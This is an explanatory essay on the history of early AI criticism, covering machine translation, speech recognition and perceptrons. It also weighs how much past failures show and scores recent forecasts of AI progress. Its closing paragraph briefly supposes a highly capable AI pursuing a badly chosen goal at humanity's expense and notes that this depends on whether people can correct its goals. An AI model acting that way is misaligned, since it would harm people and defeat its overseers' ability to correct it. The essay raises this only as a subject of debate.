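
The officials who had turned Rosenblatt down doubted that more money would have helped. Marshall Yovits, who had funded him in the early years, told Olazaran that a large machine would have been pointless. Denicoff thought that any programme makes 80 or 90 percent of its progress in the first few years. Both men had reason to defend their offices' decisions, but the failures at Stanford and SRI support their view for the 1960s.

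In the 1970s, however, the loss of support could have delayed backpropagation by about ten years. Paul Werbos had a workable version by 1974 but found hardly anyone who wanted it. If the field had had a few hundred active researchers, some of whom had spent years looking for such a method, it would probably have spread within a year or two instead of after 1986. The delay to products was almost certainly shorter. Researchers knew how to train hidden layers after 1986, but computers and data weren't good enough until about 2010 for large networks to outperform other methods at recognising speech and photographs.

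## Which of the critics' claims proved false

Bar-Hillel ended his 1960 demonstration by ruling out fully automatic, high-quality translation "for the foreseeable future", although the survey containing it ruled it out "altogether". In *The Future of Machine Translation* (1962), he wrote that machine quality "will never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific texts. The forecast held for decades, but the claim of impossibility was false. In 2025, at least one machine beat the professional human translation in nine of the 15 language pairs that WMT compared.

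The table sorts the main claims, including those of ALPAC (1966), by kind, because each kind fails in a different way. A report on existing systems is false if its author measured badly or missed a system, and a theorem is false only if its proof contains a mistake. One working system refutes a claim that something is impossible. A forecast can turn out wrong and still have been reasonable. A judgment of worth depends on who is paying and what they want.

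| Kind of claim | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Report on existing systems | ALPAC, 1966: there is no useful machine translation of general scientific text | Nearly true, but scientists at Oak Ridge were reading some |
| Report on existing systems | Pierce, 1969: recognisers reach about 95 percent accuracy with few words and few speakers | True |
| Theorem | Minsky and Papert, 1969: perceptrons whose features each examine only a few points can't compute parity or connectedness on large pictures | True |
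| Forecast | ALPAC, 1966: there is no "predictable prospect" of useful machine translation | Contested |
| Forecast | Minsky and Papert, 1969: extending perceptrons to many layers will probably be sterile | False |
| Claim of impossibility | Bar-Hillel, 1962: machine translation will never approach the quality of qualified translators | False |
| Claim of impossibility | Bar-Hillel, 1960, and Pierce, 1969: general translation and transcription are impossible without human-like knowledge | Contested |
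| Judgment of worth | Bar-Hillel, 1960: translation researchers overestimate statistics | Contested |
| Judgment of worth | ALPAC, 1966: there is no pressing need for machine translation | Defensible for three American agencies, wrong for the wider public |
| Judgment of worth | Pierce, 1969: the recognisers of the day have no sound economic use | Apparently right |

### What anyone could have predicted in 1966

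The committee wrote in one chapter that machine translation was not in "immediate prospect", and in a later one that there was no "immediate or predictable prospect" of it. The word "predictable" adds a claim about what people knew in 1966 to the claim about when success would come. To refute the second statement, one would have to show that people had good grounds at the time to expect a useful system by some date, and a success decades later doesn't show that.

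Experts of the period had no such grounds for predicting when automatic translation would arrive. In 1971 an American inquiry consulted 20 of them on the question, and their opinions about the longer term still varied widely. The committee may have leaned towards pessimism from the start, since one member, Oettinger (1963), had already agreed with the main outlines of Bar-Hillel's critique. But even Yngve, who was sure that automatic translation would come, couldn't say when.

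The committee's statement about "useful" machine translation holds up less well if "useful" means good enough for a reader in a hurry. The Air Force installed SYSTRAN only four years after the report, and the committee had printed output from one of SYSTRAN's forerunners. ALPAC also said in a footnote that excellent machine translations of "simple or selected text" had no practical significance, with experiments like the one in 1954 in mind. But weather offices produce simple text every day without anyone selecting it, and METEO was translating it by 1976. The committee's statement therefore holds for good translations of general scientific text, which nobody could have predicted, but not for rough or narrow uses, some of which were only a few years away.

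### Whether the task requires human knowledge

Bar-Hillel and Pierce said a machine could not do the general task without knowledge like a person's, so a machine that does the task refutes them only if it lacks that knowledge.

*Implications of an Early Experiment in Speech Understanding* (1989), a Bell Labs paper, still described transcription as "arguably impossible" without some ability to understand the message. Machines made much progress in speech recognition without that ability.

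In the early 1970s, researchers expected that using knowledge of language and subject matter might take major breakthroughs in AI. IBM's Tangora later typed dictation with a 20,000-word vocabulary, using only word counts to predict what a speaker might say. Instead of those breakthroughs, researchers mostly got better statistics, faster computers and, eventually, trillions of words of text.

By 2017 speech recognisers transcribed one collection of telephone calls as accurately as professionals doing routine work. The recognisers had far less knowledge of English and the world than any native speaker, so transcription of that quality did not require as much knowledge as Pierce had claimed. Careful human transcribers were still more accurate on family calls, and their knowledge may explain part of that lead.

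Translation depends on knowledge of the subject. In 1962, Bar-Hillel gave the example of "slow neutrons and protons". A French translator has to write *neutrons lents et protons* if only the neutrons are slow, and *neutrons et protons lents* if both are. A physicist usually knows which is meant, but Bar-Hillel thought computers could not conceivably have any counterpart to this knowledge.

Large neural models now handle many such cases, and one interpretation is that their success refutes the condition. Nobody gives them facts about neutrons or playpens, and training only adjusts their weights to predict words. *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015) points out that building a neural translation system takes a parallel corpus and almost no linguistic knowledge. On this view, Bar-Hillel and Pierce mistook the way people do the task for the only way to do it.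 *Learning Probabilistic Models of Word Sense Disambiguation* (2007) accepts that resolving "pen" from hand-supplied facts would take an impractical amount of knowledge, but proposes learning from large amounts of text instead.

On the other reading, the models satisfy the condition because they acquired the knowledge in training, even though their builders did not put it in. Macklovitch (1995) divided Bar-Hillel's requirement into expectations about the sizes of pens and playpens and the ability to reason with those expectations. A model that has both meets the requirement, regardless of where it got them. The story about little John never mentions sizes, but a model can learn from the many other texts that contain clues about how big boxes and playpens are.

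If pattern matching without such knowledge were enough, systems that translate ordinary text well should also do well on sentences like Bar-Hillel's. *The Box is in the Pen* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,200 Chinese examples that require common sense to translate into English. For each, a system had to choose the correct translation from two. No neural system of the time was right on more than 60.1 percent of them, when guessing would give 50 percent, or consistent on more than 31 percent of related examples. *Revisiting Commonsense Reasoning in Machine Translation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues) later found that adding knowledge from pretraining, an earlier round of training on other text, was effective. These results favour the second reading for sentences that depend on facts about the world. The first reading fits the many other sentences that statistical systems translated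 tolerably without such facts.

Tests of more recent models are harder to interpret. *Evaluating o1-Like LLMs* (2025) used the same kind of examples to compare ordinary language models with models that reason in writing before they answer. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, did best on ambiguous words, but the ordinary models did better on ambiguous sentence structure because the reasoning models tended to invent missing context. *New Trends for Modern Machine Translation with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found no significant difference between four models, but attributes this to automatic scoring, which marks down good translations that differ from the reference. *Translate With Care* (2025) reports that models left out up to 32 percent of the text in sentences that required reasoning. All these models are well over a year old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

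Bar-Hillel was wrong to say "never" to fully automatic translation when he knew of a possible solution that nobody had yet been able to try. He wrote that full automation would need storage for trillions of bits, machines that learn, or both (Bar-Hillel, 1953). A language model with 200 billion 16-bit weights takes up 3.2 trillion bits, all of them learned. In 1962 Bar-Hillel called speculation about using learning machines for translation "premature" at best, which was fair at the time.

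### Whether the dismissed methods were the ones that succeeded

ALPAC judged translation programs built from dictionaries and handwritten rules. Such programs became useful, as SYSTRAN and METEO showed, but they never came close to human quality on general text. Statistical and then neural methods did. The committee had not dismissed those methods, and its list of research worth supporting included "statistics".

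Bar-Hillel came closer to dismissing the statistical approach that eventually succeeded. In his 1960 survey, he described the enthusiasm for statistics as left over from the early 1950s, when many people thought that the statistical theory of communication would solve most problems of communication. IBM's group later started from that theory. Bar-Hillel also criticised researchers at RAND for working out Russian grammar afresh from a collection of texts, arguing that existing grammars and dictionaries already rested on far more text than any new team could study.

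That argument was good while people had to do the reading, but it no longer held once a program could count words in 1.8 million pairs of sentences. RAND's method also differed from IBM's, because people at RAND still wrote the rules. But Bar-Hillel rejected the principle behind IBM's method too, insisting that a machine should never choose a translation by frequency alone.

Pierce was right to doubt the speech recognition techniques of 1969, but wrong to expect so little from pattern matching in general. Early recognisers compared sounds with fixed templates, which hidden Markov models later replaced. Kenneth Church, in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far*, classes hidden Markov models as pattern matching of the kind Pierce objected to. They too compare sounds with stored patterns, without any representation of what the speaker means.

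Neural networks are the clearest case of critics dismissing something that later worked. In their 1969 book, Minsky and Papert suspected that adding layers would be fruitless. They offered this only as an intuition, so Church and Liberman overstate it when they write that the book argued that non-linear networks would in general be impossible to train.

Minsky and Papert did make a flat claim in 1988, which Church quotes: "Multilayer networks will be no more able to recognize connectedness than are perceptrons." He reports that a 2006 textbook by Christopher Bishop dismissed their position as an "incorrect conjecture" and pointed to the many practical uses of neural networks. Reading postcodes is no evidence about connectedness, but a simple design shows that the 1988 sentence is false as it stands:

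1. The first layer marks the first black point in the picture, in reading order.
2. Each later layer copies the picture and the marks, and also marks every black point next to a marked one.
3. After enough layers, the marks cover everything connected to the starting point. The output unit switches on if no black point is left unmarked.

Ordinary threshold units can do every step. A picture of 10 by 10 points needs at most about 100 layers of 200 units, whereas the order a perceptron needs for this task grows without limit as pictures get larger. The design needs more layers for larger pictures, so it resembles the loops that Minsky thought necessary. Training would not necessarily find this design.

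### Church's defence of the critics

Church helped bring statistical methods back in the 1990s, so he had no obvious reason to defend their opponents. But he argues that his generation mostly ignored the objections of Pierce, Chomsky and Minsky instead of answering them. Funding returned because the new methods produced steady results on easier problems, even though the objections remained unanswered.

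Pierce objected that accuracy figures were hard to interpret, and he called pattern matching "artful deception" that was likely to succeed sooner than science. His example was ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist well enough to impress people although it understood nothing. In 1993 David Roe and Jay Wilpon replied that speech recognition had gone from a "futile" effort to a commercial reality. But their evidence was a tutorial on hidden Markov models and the finding that recognisers were quite accurate in the laboratory but made far more errors in real conditions. Church points out that this evidence fits Pierce's complaints, since it consists of pattern matching and results that are hard to interpret.

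Chomsky had proved that a machine with a fixed number of states, such as a hidden Markov model, can't keep track of clauses nested without limit. A sentence that begins "If either" needs an "or" and then perhaps a "then", and the clauses between these words can contain more sentences of the same kind. Church conceded that clauses in real texts rarely nest more than two or three deep, and that attempts to handle connections between distant words had usually broken more sentences than they fixed. He still expected the easy gains from neighbouring words to run out.

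Minsky and Papert's exclusive-or problem turned up in customer comments at the telephone company AT&T. Annotators had marked each comment as good or bad for the company. An insult like "Mickey Mouse" was bad for AT&T if it described AT&T, but good if it described a competitor. A classifier that adds up a weight for each word can't represent this, because the same insult would need a negative weight in one comment and a positive weight in the other. Programs for detecting opinions therefore tended to ignore the words that expressed the strongest opinions, and many popular methods still had this limitation in 2011.

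Church was right about the limits of word counts and weighted sums. Networks with hidden layers and attention, which can connect distant words and represent exclusive-or, have since replaced them. But he expected researchers to make more use of linguistics, and ten years later Church and Liberman acknowledged that the next generation had turned to neural networks instead.

DARPA's shared tests had also addressed Pierce's complaint about evaluation better than Church allows. Pierce's complaint about pattern matching applies at least as well to neural networks. Church and Liberman quote a joke by Le Cun, who asks whether something that works in practice also works in theory. His serious reply is that theory often follows invention, as thermodynamics followed the steam engine. That justifies building the systems, but it doesn't provide the understanding of language that Pierce wanted from science.

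### An application that nearly everyone uses

Church thought Pierce would have judged applied work by its business case, and that speech recognition and translation still failed this test in 2011. He argued that after decades of investment, they should have produced something that "almost everyone would use almost every day", like the telephone or Google's search engine. He conceded that they might one day.

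The doubt was reasonable in 2011 but is much weaker now. Google reported in 2026 that more than a billion people use it each month to translate about a trillion words. At the $16 per thousand words that the Joint Publications Research Service charged in the 1960s, this would cost $16 billion a month. Most of this demand could exist only once translation was nearly free, which is why ALPAC found no pressing need for it.

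The committee had also suggested, in an appendix, that "cheap, hasty, and truncated jobs might be better done by humans than by machines", but machines turned out to be most useful for cheap and hasty jobs. The committee's evidence was a test in which interpreters dictated translations at 21 words a minute. At that speed, translating a trillion words a month would take about five million people working eight hours every working day.

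For speech, Whitehead (2026) reports in *Gemini Passes 1 Billion Monthly Users* that voice has become the main way people use Google's AI app. Neither figure quite meets Church's standard. A billion people is about one in eight worldwide, and monthly totals include people who use a service only once in a month. Including other companies' services would raise the numbers, but nobody has published a count of daily users across all of them. The figures also don't measure profit, and Google provides most of its translations for free.

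## How much three comebacks show about judging a field after failure

Machine translation, neural networks and speech recognition all broke early promises, lost support and later succeeded. Their comebacks can seem to show that a record of broken promises is weak evidence against a field's later claims, and people now apply this lesson to AI in general.

A broken promise shows that researchers misjudged a problem they were attacking with the methods of the day, but it shows much less about what other methods, more data or faster computers could do. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in *Communications of the ACM*, quotes Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook on AI, which dismissed learning programs that start from a random network because "none of them have met with any degree of success". That was a harsh but defensible summary of past results. Three years later, *Nature* published a paper on backpropagation,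 a method for training such networks.

The same history also supports the opposite lesson, that forecasts of success come decades too early. In 1954 Dostert thought translation might be three to five years away, but free translation reached the web more than forty years later. In 1958 the Navy's newsletter looked forward to a machine that would recognise trees and people, and neural networks won the ImageNet contest 54 years later. Multiplying Dostert's estimate by ten would have given 30 to 50 years, a much better forecast than his own and also better than Bar-Hillel's "never".

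### "Never" and "not soon"

A missed deadline is good evidence that a field won't succeed soon, but it does little to show that the field will never succeed. Suppose a sponsor thinks there is an even chance that a field's promoters have judged their problem correctly. If they have, the field has a 90 percent chance of succeeding in any decade. If they have badly underestimated the problem, the chance is only 10 percent. The sponsor should therefore put the chance of success within ten years at 50 percent.

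Ten years pass and nothing works. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the promoters were right falls from 50 percent to 10 percent, and the chance of success in the next decade falls to 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 18 percent. But the chance of success within the next fifty years is still about 47 percent. The sponsor could reasonably stop expecting a product but would be wrong to call the goal impossible. These numbers are invented and depend on the chance per decade staying the same, whereas cheaper computers or a new method would raise it.

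Some people at the time did distinguish a field's long-term promise from its near-term prospects. In a study for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, Muehlhauser (2016) reviews old AI forecasts and quotes the information theorist Claude Shannon on attempts to simulate nerve cells. Shannon wrote in 1963, 23 years before backpropagation became well known, that this work was important and had a long-range future, but that he did not expect much "in the way of spectacular results within the next decade or two".

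At a panel discussion in 1961, Marvin Minsky bet that an IBM 704 with the right program could read printed letters faster than a person. John Pierce replied sarcastically, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait ..." By the time Pierce died in 2002, computers other than the 704 routinely read print.

A forecast can also come true even if there was no good reason to believe it when it was made. Edmund Berkeley's 1949 book on "giant brains" envisaged machines that would act as stenographers, translators and psychiatrists, at a time when the ENIAC computer did 500 multiplications a second. In *AI*, a column for a manufacturing magazine, Rodney Brooks (1988), a roboticist then at MIT, gave this as an example of unwarranted expectations. In 2025 he admitted that the first two machines now exist. He called Berkeley "directionally right" but said that nobody in 1949 could have known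 whether or when such machines would come. That is fair, and it means that a sceptic who said "not for decades" in 1949 also had the better forecast.

### Two shares that are easy to confuse

A history of comebacks includes only fields that eventually succeeded, so it can't show how often dismissed fields recover. It can show that many successes were once out of favour, but that can be true even if only a small share of dismissed approaches later succeed.

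| | Later succeed | Never succeed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critics dismissed the approach | 12 | 108 | 120 |
| Critics never dismissed it | 8 | 12 | 20 |

In this example, dismissal is quite strong evidence of failure, because only 10 percent of the dismissed approaches succeeded, compared with 40 percent of the others. Someone who reads only the histories of the 20 successes will find that critics had dismissed 12 of them, or 60 percent, and may decide that critics are usually wrong, even though they were right about 108 of the 120 approaches they dismissed.

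Nobody seems to have compiled a table of written-off fields showing which recovered and which did not. It would be hard to do, since people write fewer histories of ideas that went nowhere. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks (2026) notes that people declared neural networks dead many times, but he also thinks that extraordinary hype is far more common than extraordinary technology. His examples of hype include the metaverse, IBM's Watson and molecular nanotechnology. He gives no count, and the list mixes marketing fads with research programmes, so it is only a reminder that such a table would include many failures.

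### Approaches that did not return

Several AI approaches from the 1980s are candidates for the "never succeed" column. The most important was the expert system, a program that applied rules written by hand after interviews with specialists. The best-known one, XCON, started with 480 rules and worked out how to configure computers for the manufacturer DEC. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, but the rules needed constant upkeep, and by 1989 the company had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Other companies that bought expert systems found that they also had to hire experts to maintain them, and few could afford as many as DEC.

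Other projects depended on the same ideas. Two companies from MIT sold workstations with processors designed for LISP, until cheaper, ordinary computers could run the language well enough. In 1981 Japan announced a ten-year Fifth Generation project to build intelligent computers, but its specialised machines found little use outside the project. Doug Lenat's Cyc project set out to write down everyday knowledge by hand, which Lenat expected to take about 2,000 person-years. Its owners still license it, with some 30 million rules, but it was meant to learn the rest by reading newspapers and did not.

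A technology could succeed despite early doubts and a university origin. Communications of the ACM compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as bold ideas whose practicality was disputed, and start-ups sold both at about the same time. Relational databases became standard in business, while the market for expert systems collapsed.

The number of comebacks depends on whether one counts goals or methods. Cyc's goal was a machine with enough general knowledge to learn from ordinary text, and large language models have come much closer to it than Cyc did. DARPA gave up on its autonomous land vehicle in 1987, and driverless taxis now carry passengers in American cities, with some remote human help. If these count as comebacks, AI goals return quite often, because people keep wanting the same things and each generation of computers gives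 them another chance to build them.

Abandoned methods have a worse record than abandoned goals. LISP processors, hand-built expert systems and the Fifth Generation's logic machines have not returned in the form their builders promised, though businesses still use plenty of software with rules in it. Of the three comebacks, translation and speech recognition are goals, and only neural networks are a method. Statistical translation, which researchers tried and dropped in the 1950s, is perhaps a second method that came back. So the history supports persisting with a goal much more than persisting with a particular method.

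### Three comebacks with shared causes

The three cases are also not fully independent evidence. Pierce was behind two of the write-offs. IBM's speech group brought its methods, and some of its people, into translation. Neural networks then took over both fields within a few years of each other, using the same kind of graphics processors.

Three comebacks are weaker evidence of how often dismissed approaches recover if their outcomes were linked. Suppose one person thinks that 10 percent of dismissed approaches come back and another thinks that 50 percent do. If three dismissed approaches were picked at random and their outcomes were independent, all three coming back would be 125 times as likely on the second view (0.5³ against 0.1³). If the three could only succeed or fail together, it would be only five times as likely (0.5 against 0.1).

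But nobody picked these three cases at random. If someone searched 50 independent dismissed approaches for at least three that came back, the probability of finding three would be 89 percent on the first view and practically 100 percent on the second, so finding them hardly favours either view. The three cases do refute the claim that dismissed approaches never succeed, but few people would defend that claim.

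### What each mistake costs

A sponsor can justify continuing to fund a field even when the chance of success is low. Suppose a small programme costs $2 million a year for twenty years, $40 million in total, and has a 10 percent chance of making a useful technology arrive three years sooner. If each year of use is worth $500 million, the expected gain is 0.1 × 3 × $500 million = $150 million. A programme that cost $400 million and had the same expected gain would lose money.

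The gain here is getting the technology three years sooner, since it would have arrived eventually. Enthusiasts who compare the whole value of machine translation today with the money saved by the ALPAC cuts greatly overstate the loss. The cuts lost only the value of having the technology earlier, and for translation the delay was probably short.

Funding a dead end is also easier to notice than abandoning a good field. A sponsor can see how much it spent on a dead end and how little came of it, but it may never learn what an abandoned field would have produced, particularly if the researchers leave for other work. This is a good reason to keep funding a few small groups in a disappointing field, but not to pay for large-scale development, as DARPA did in the 1980s when it assumed that existing methods would work once the hardware improved.

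### The record of predictions about human-level AI

People today most often cite this history as a reason to discount anyone who promises human-level machines, on the grounds that AI researchers have repeatedly promised them and failed to deliver. Muehlhauser traced famous forecasts to their sources and found that the record of failure is real but less extensive than its reputation suggests.

Some forecasts were as bad as people say. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that by 1978 machines would start designing better machines and set off an explosive advance in science. By 1970 he had moved a similar prediction to about 1994, give or take ten years. But other forecasts are less clear-cut. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. The line is often repeated, but the article was full of errors and Minsky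 denied having said it. Herbert Simon did write in 1960 that machines would be capable of any human work within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in many jobs, including operating earth-moving equipment.

Brooks himself misquoted a source in his 1988 column, writing that a distinguished Stanford professor had predicted that neural networks would make programming obsolete by 1963. When he checked the 1962 paper by Bernard Widrow that he had probably had in mind, he found only a prediction that people would teach a future computer with examples "in the language of men". He admitted overstating it.

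Researchers as a group did not share the optimism either. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 percent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent expected them in 20 to 50 years, and the largest group, 42 percent, expected them to take more than 50 years.

Muehlhauser dates the peak of the hype to 1956–1973. He thinks most experts then learned from the failure and stopped discussing human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems. A collection of 65 published forecasts contains only three from 1971 to 1992, and senior researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" in 1984 to warn younger colleagues against overclaiming. On this account, one generation made exaggerated claims about human-level AI and the next was careful, so the field did not repeat the mistake every decade.

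He warns against reading much into the collection, because about 70 percent of the forecasts come from three groups: the first AI scientists, a circle of 1990s futurists, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. He also can't say whether he would have resisted the early hype. He guesses that fifteen hours of study and talks with optimists might have won him over, while forty hours of serious investigation would probably have brought him close to the views of Shannon and Pierce.

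Counting only failed predictions introduces another bias, which AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains with a made-up example. In a variant of that example, equal numbers of people predict human-level AI in 10, 20 and 30 years, in each of 1985, 1995 and 2005. By 2010, the failures are the ten-year forecasts from 1985 and 1995 and the twenty-year ones from 1985. The failed forecasts were for about 13 years ahead on average, compared with 20 for all the forecasts, because most of the longer forecasts hadn't had time to fail. A list of failures therefore makes forecasters look rasher than they were, much as a list of comebacks makes critics look more foolish.

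### Brooks's warnings

Brooks is one of the best-known people to use this history as a reason for caution now. In his 1988 column he noted that the old-timers, "immunized" by the neural networks of the early 1960s, seemed less keen on the revival than the new converts. He was right that the networks of 1988 would not solve the world's problems. But the same column said that expert systems were "here to stay", and neural networks took over the field instead, so having lived through one disappointment was not much help in judging which method would last.

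Almost thirty years later, Brooks (2017) wrote that people had overestimated AI in the 1960s and the 1980s and were doing so again. As evidence that machines were nowhere near improving themselves, he said that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. That claim described programs in 2017, and it was soon out of date. By 2025 he listed programming among the more consistently successful uses of language models.

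Brooks's dated predictions have done better. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) reports that his 2018 forecasts about self-driving cars, robots, AI and space travel held up well and were, if anything, slightly too optimistic. The scoring slightly favors him, because many of the forecasts are that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, which is correct even if it happens late or never. He also takes credit for predicting that the next big thing in AI, which turned out to be language models, would emerge between 2023 and 2027. But the original prediction, reprinted in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), was for the next big thing "beyond deep learning", which doesn't describe language models because they are a form of deep learning.

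Brooks's newest argument, in *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does* (2026), doesn't depend on past failures. He grants that neural networks and reinforcement learning, which trains by reward, have had "tremendous success after success". But he compares them to steam power, which transformed the world for two centuries before engineers found that it was no good for aeroplanes. He argues that neural networks may also reach a limit, so people should work on successors now. This is sensible advice about research, but it is little use as a forecast, because it would hold whether neural networks lasted another two years or another hundred.

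### Whether recent caution was excessive

The last two years offer a direct test, because many people made numerical forecasts of what AI would do. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts in October. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders mostly overestimated it, but only slightly. The table gives some of the results, including two of Todd's own forecasts, which were bolder than most.

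| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

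Mathematics was the biggest surprise. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Todd had estimated a 7 percent chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

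Other scorings of AI forecasts mostly agree, with exceptions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models beat expectations on three well-known tests in an earlier tournament, and that superforecasters again underestimated progress the most. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, close to the actual result of 40.7 percent, but that the same group's forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 points too low. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress was slower than in their own scenario of very rapid progress, at about 65 percent of its pace, a figure they later revised to about 75 percent.

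Recent caution about AI capabilities was excessive, by a wide margin in mathematics, but it is less clear that the old disappointments caused that caution. Todd blames his own errors on not knowing whether a speed-up that began in 2024 would last, and on misreading how benchmark scores usually rise. On their usual curve, going from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20 percent.

Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, suggests another cause. When 352 AI experts predicted 32 milestones in 2016, six arrived earlier than predicted and six later. A similar panel in 2022 predicted dates that were too late for all nine milestones that could be scored, some of which AI had already reached. Over those six years, the typical predicted date had moved three years later. Alexander thinks many experts give a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as five for a fairly hard problem,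 regardless of when they are asked. People who answer like this will predict dates that are too late whenever progress speeds up, even if they don't know about ALPAC.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both experts and superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact over the nine months to spring 2026.

### From benchmark scores to AGI and risk

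Todd's results don't show when artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human abilities, will arrive. Benchmarks cover tasks with checkable answers, and much human work isn't like that. Most forecasters, including Todd, badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics but correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Someone who had inferred the economic effects from the test scores would have predicted them less accurately.

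The forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In 2016, experts gave a median date of 2061 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the median was 2138. A score on a mathematics test can't show which of these answers to trust.

Individual records are a poor guide as well. Marcus (2026) points out in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that Musk predicted in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any one human by the end of 2025. That did not happen, and Musk now expects AI to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI hype, has offered to bet a million dollars against this. But according to Todd, Marcus also dismissed as "pure fantasy" a forecast by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, of advances in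 mathematics that have since happened.

Claims about risk need premises beyond the speed of progress. In 2017 Brooks dismissed the worry that a very capable machine might pursue a badly chosen goal at humanity's expense. He argued that a machine clever enough to subvert human society would also understand the harm it was doing. The obvious reply is that it could understand the harm without caring about it. Settling this disagreement depends on what goals training produces and whether people can correct them, and FrontierMath measures neither. Brooks could have been right about either the speed of progress or the danger and wrong about the other, though faster progress does leave less time to find out how dangerous such machines are.
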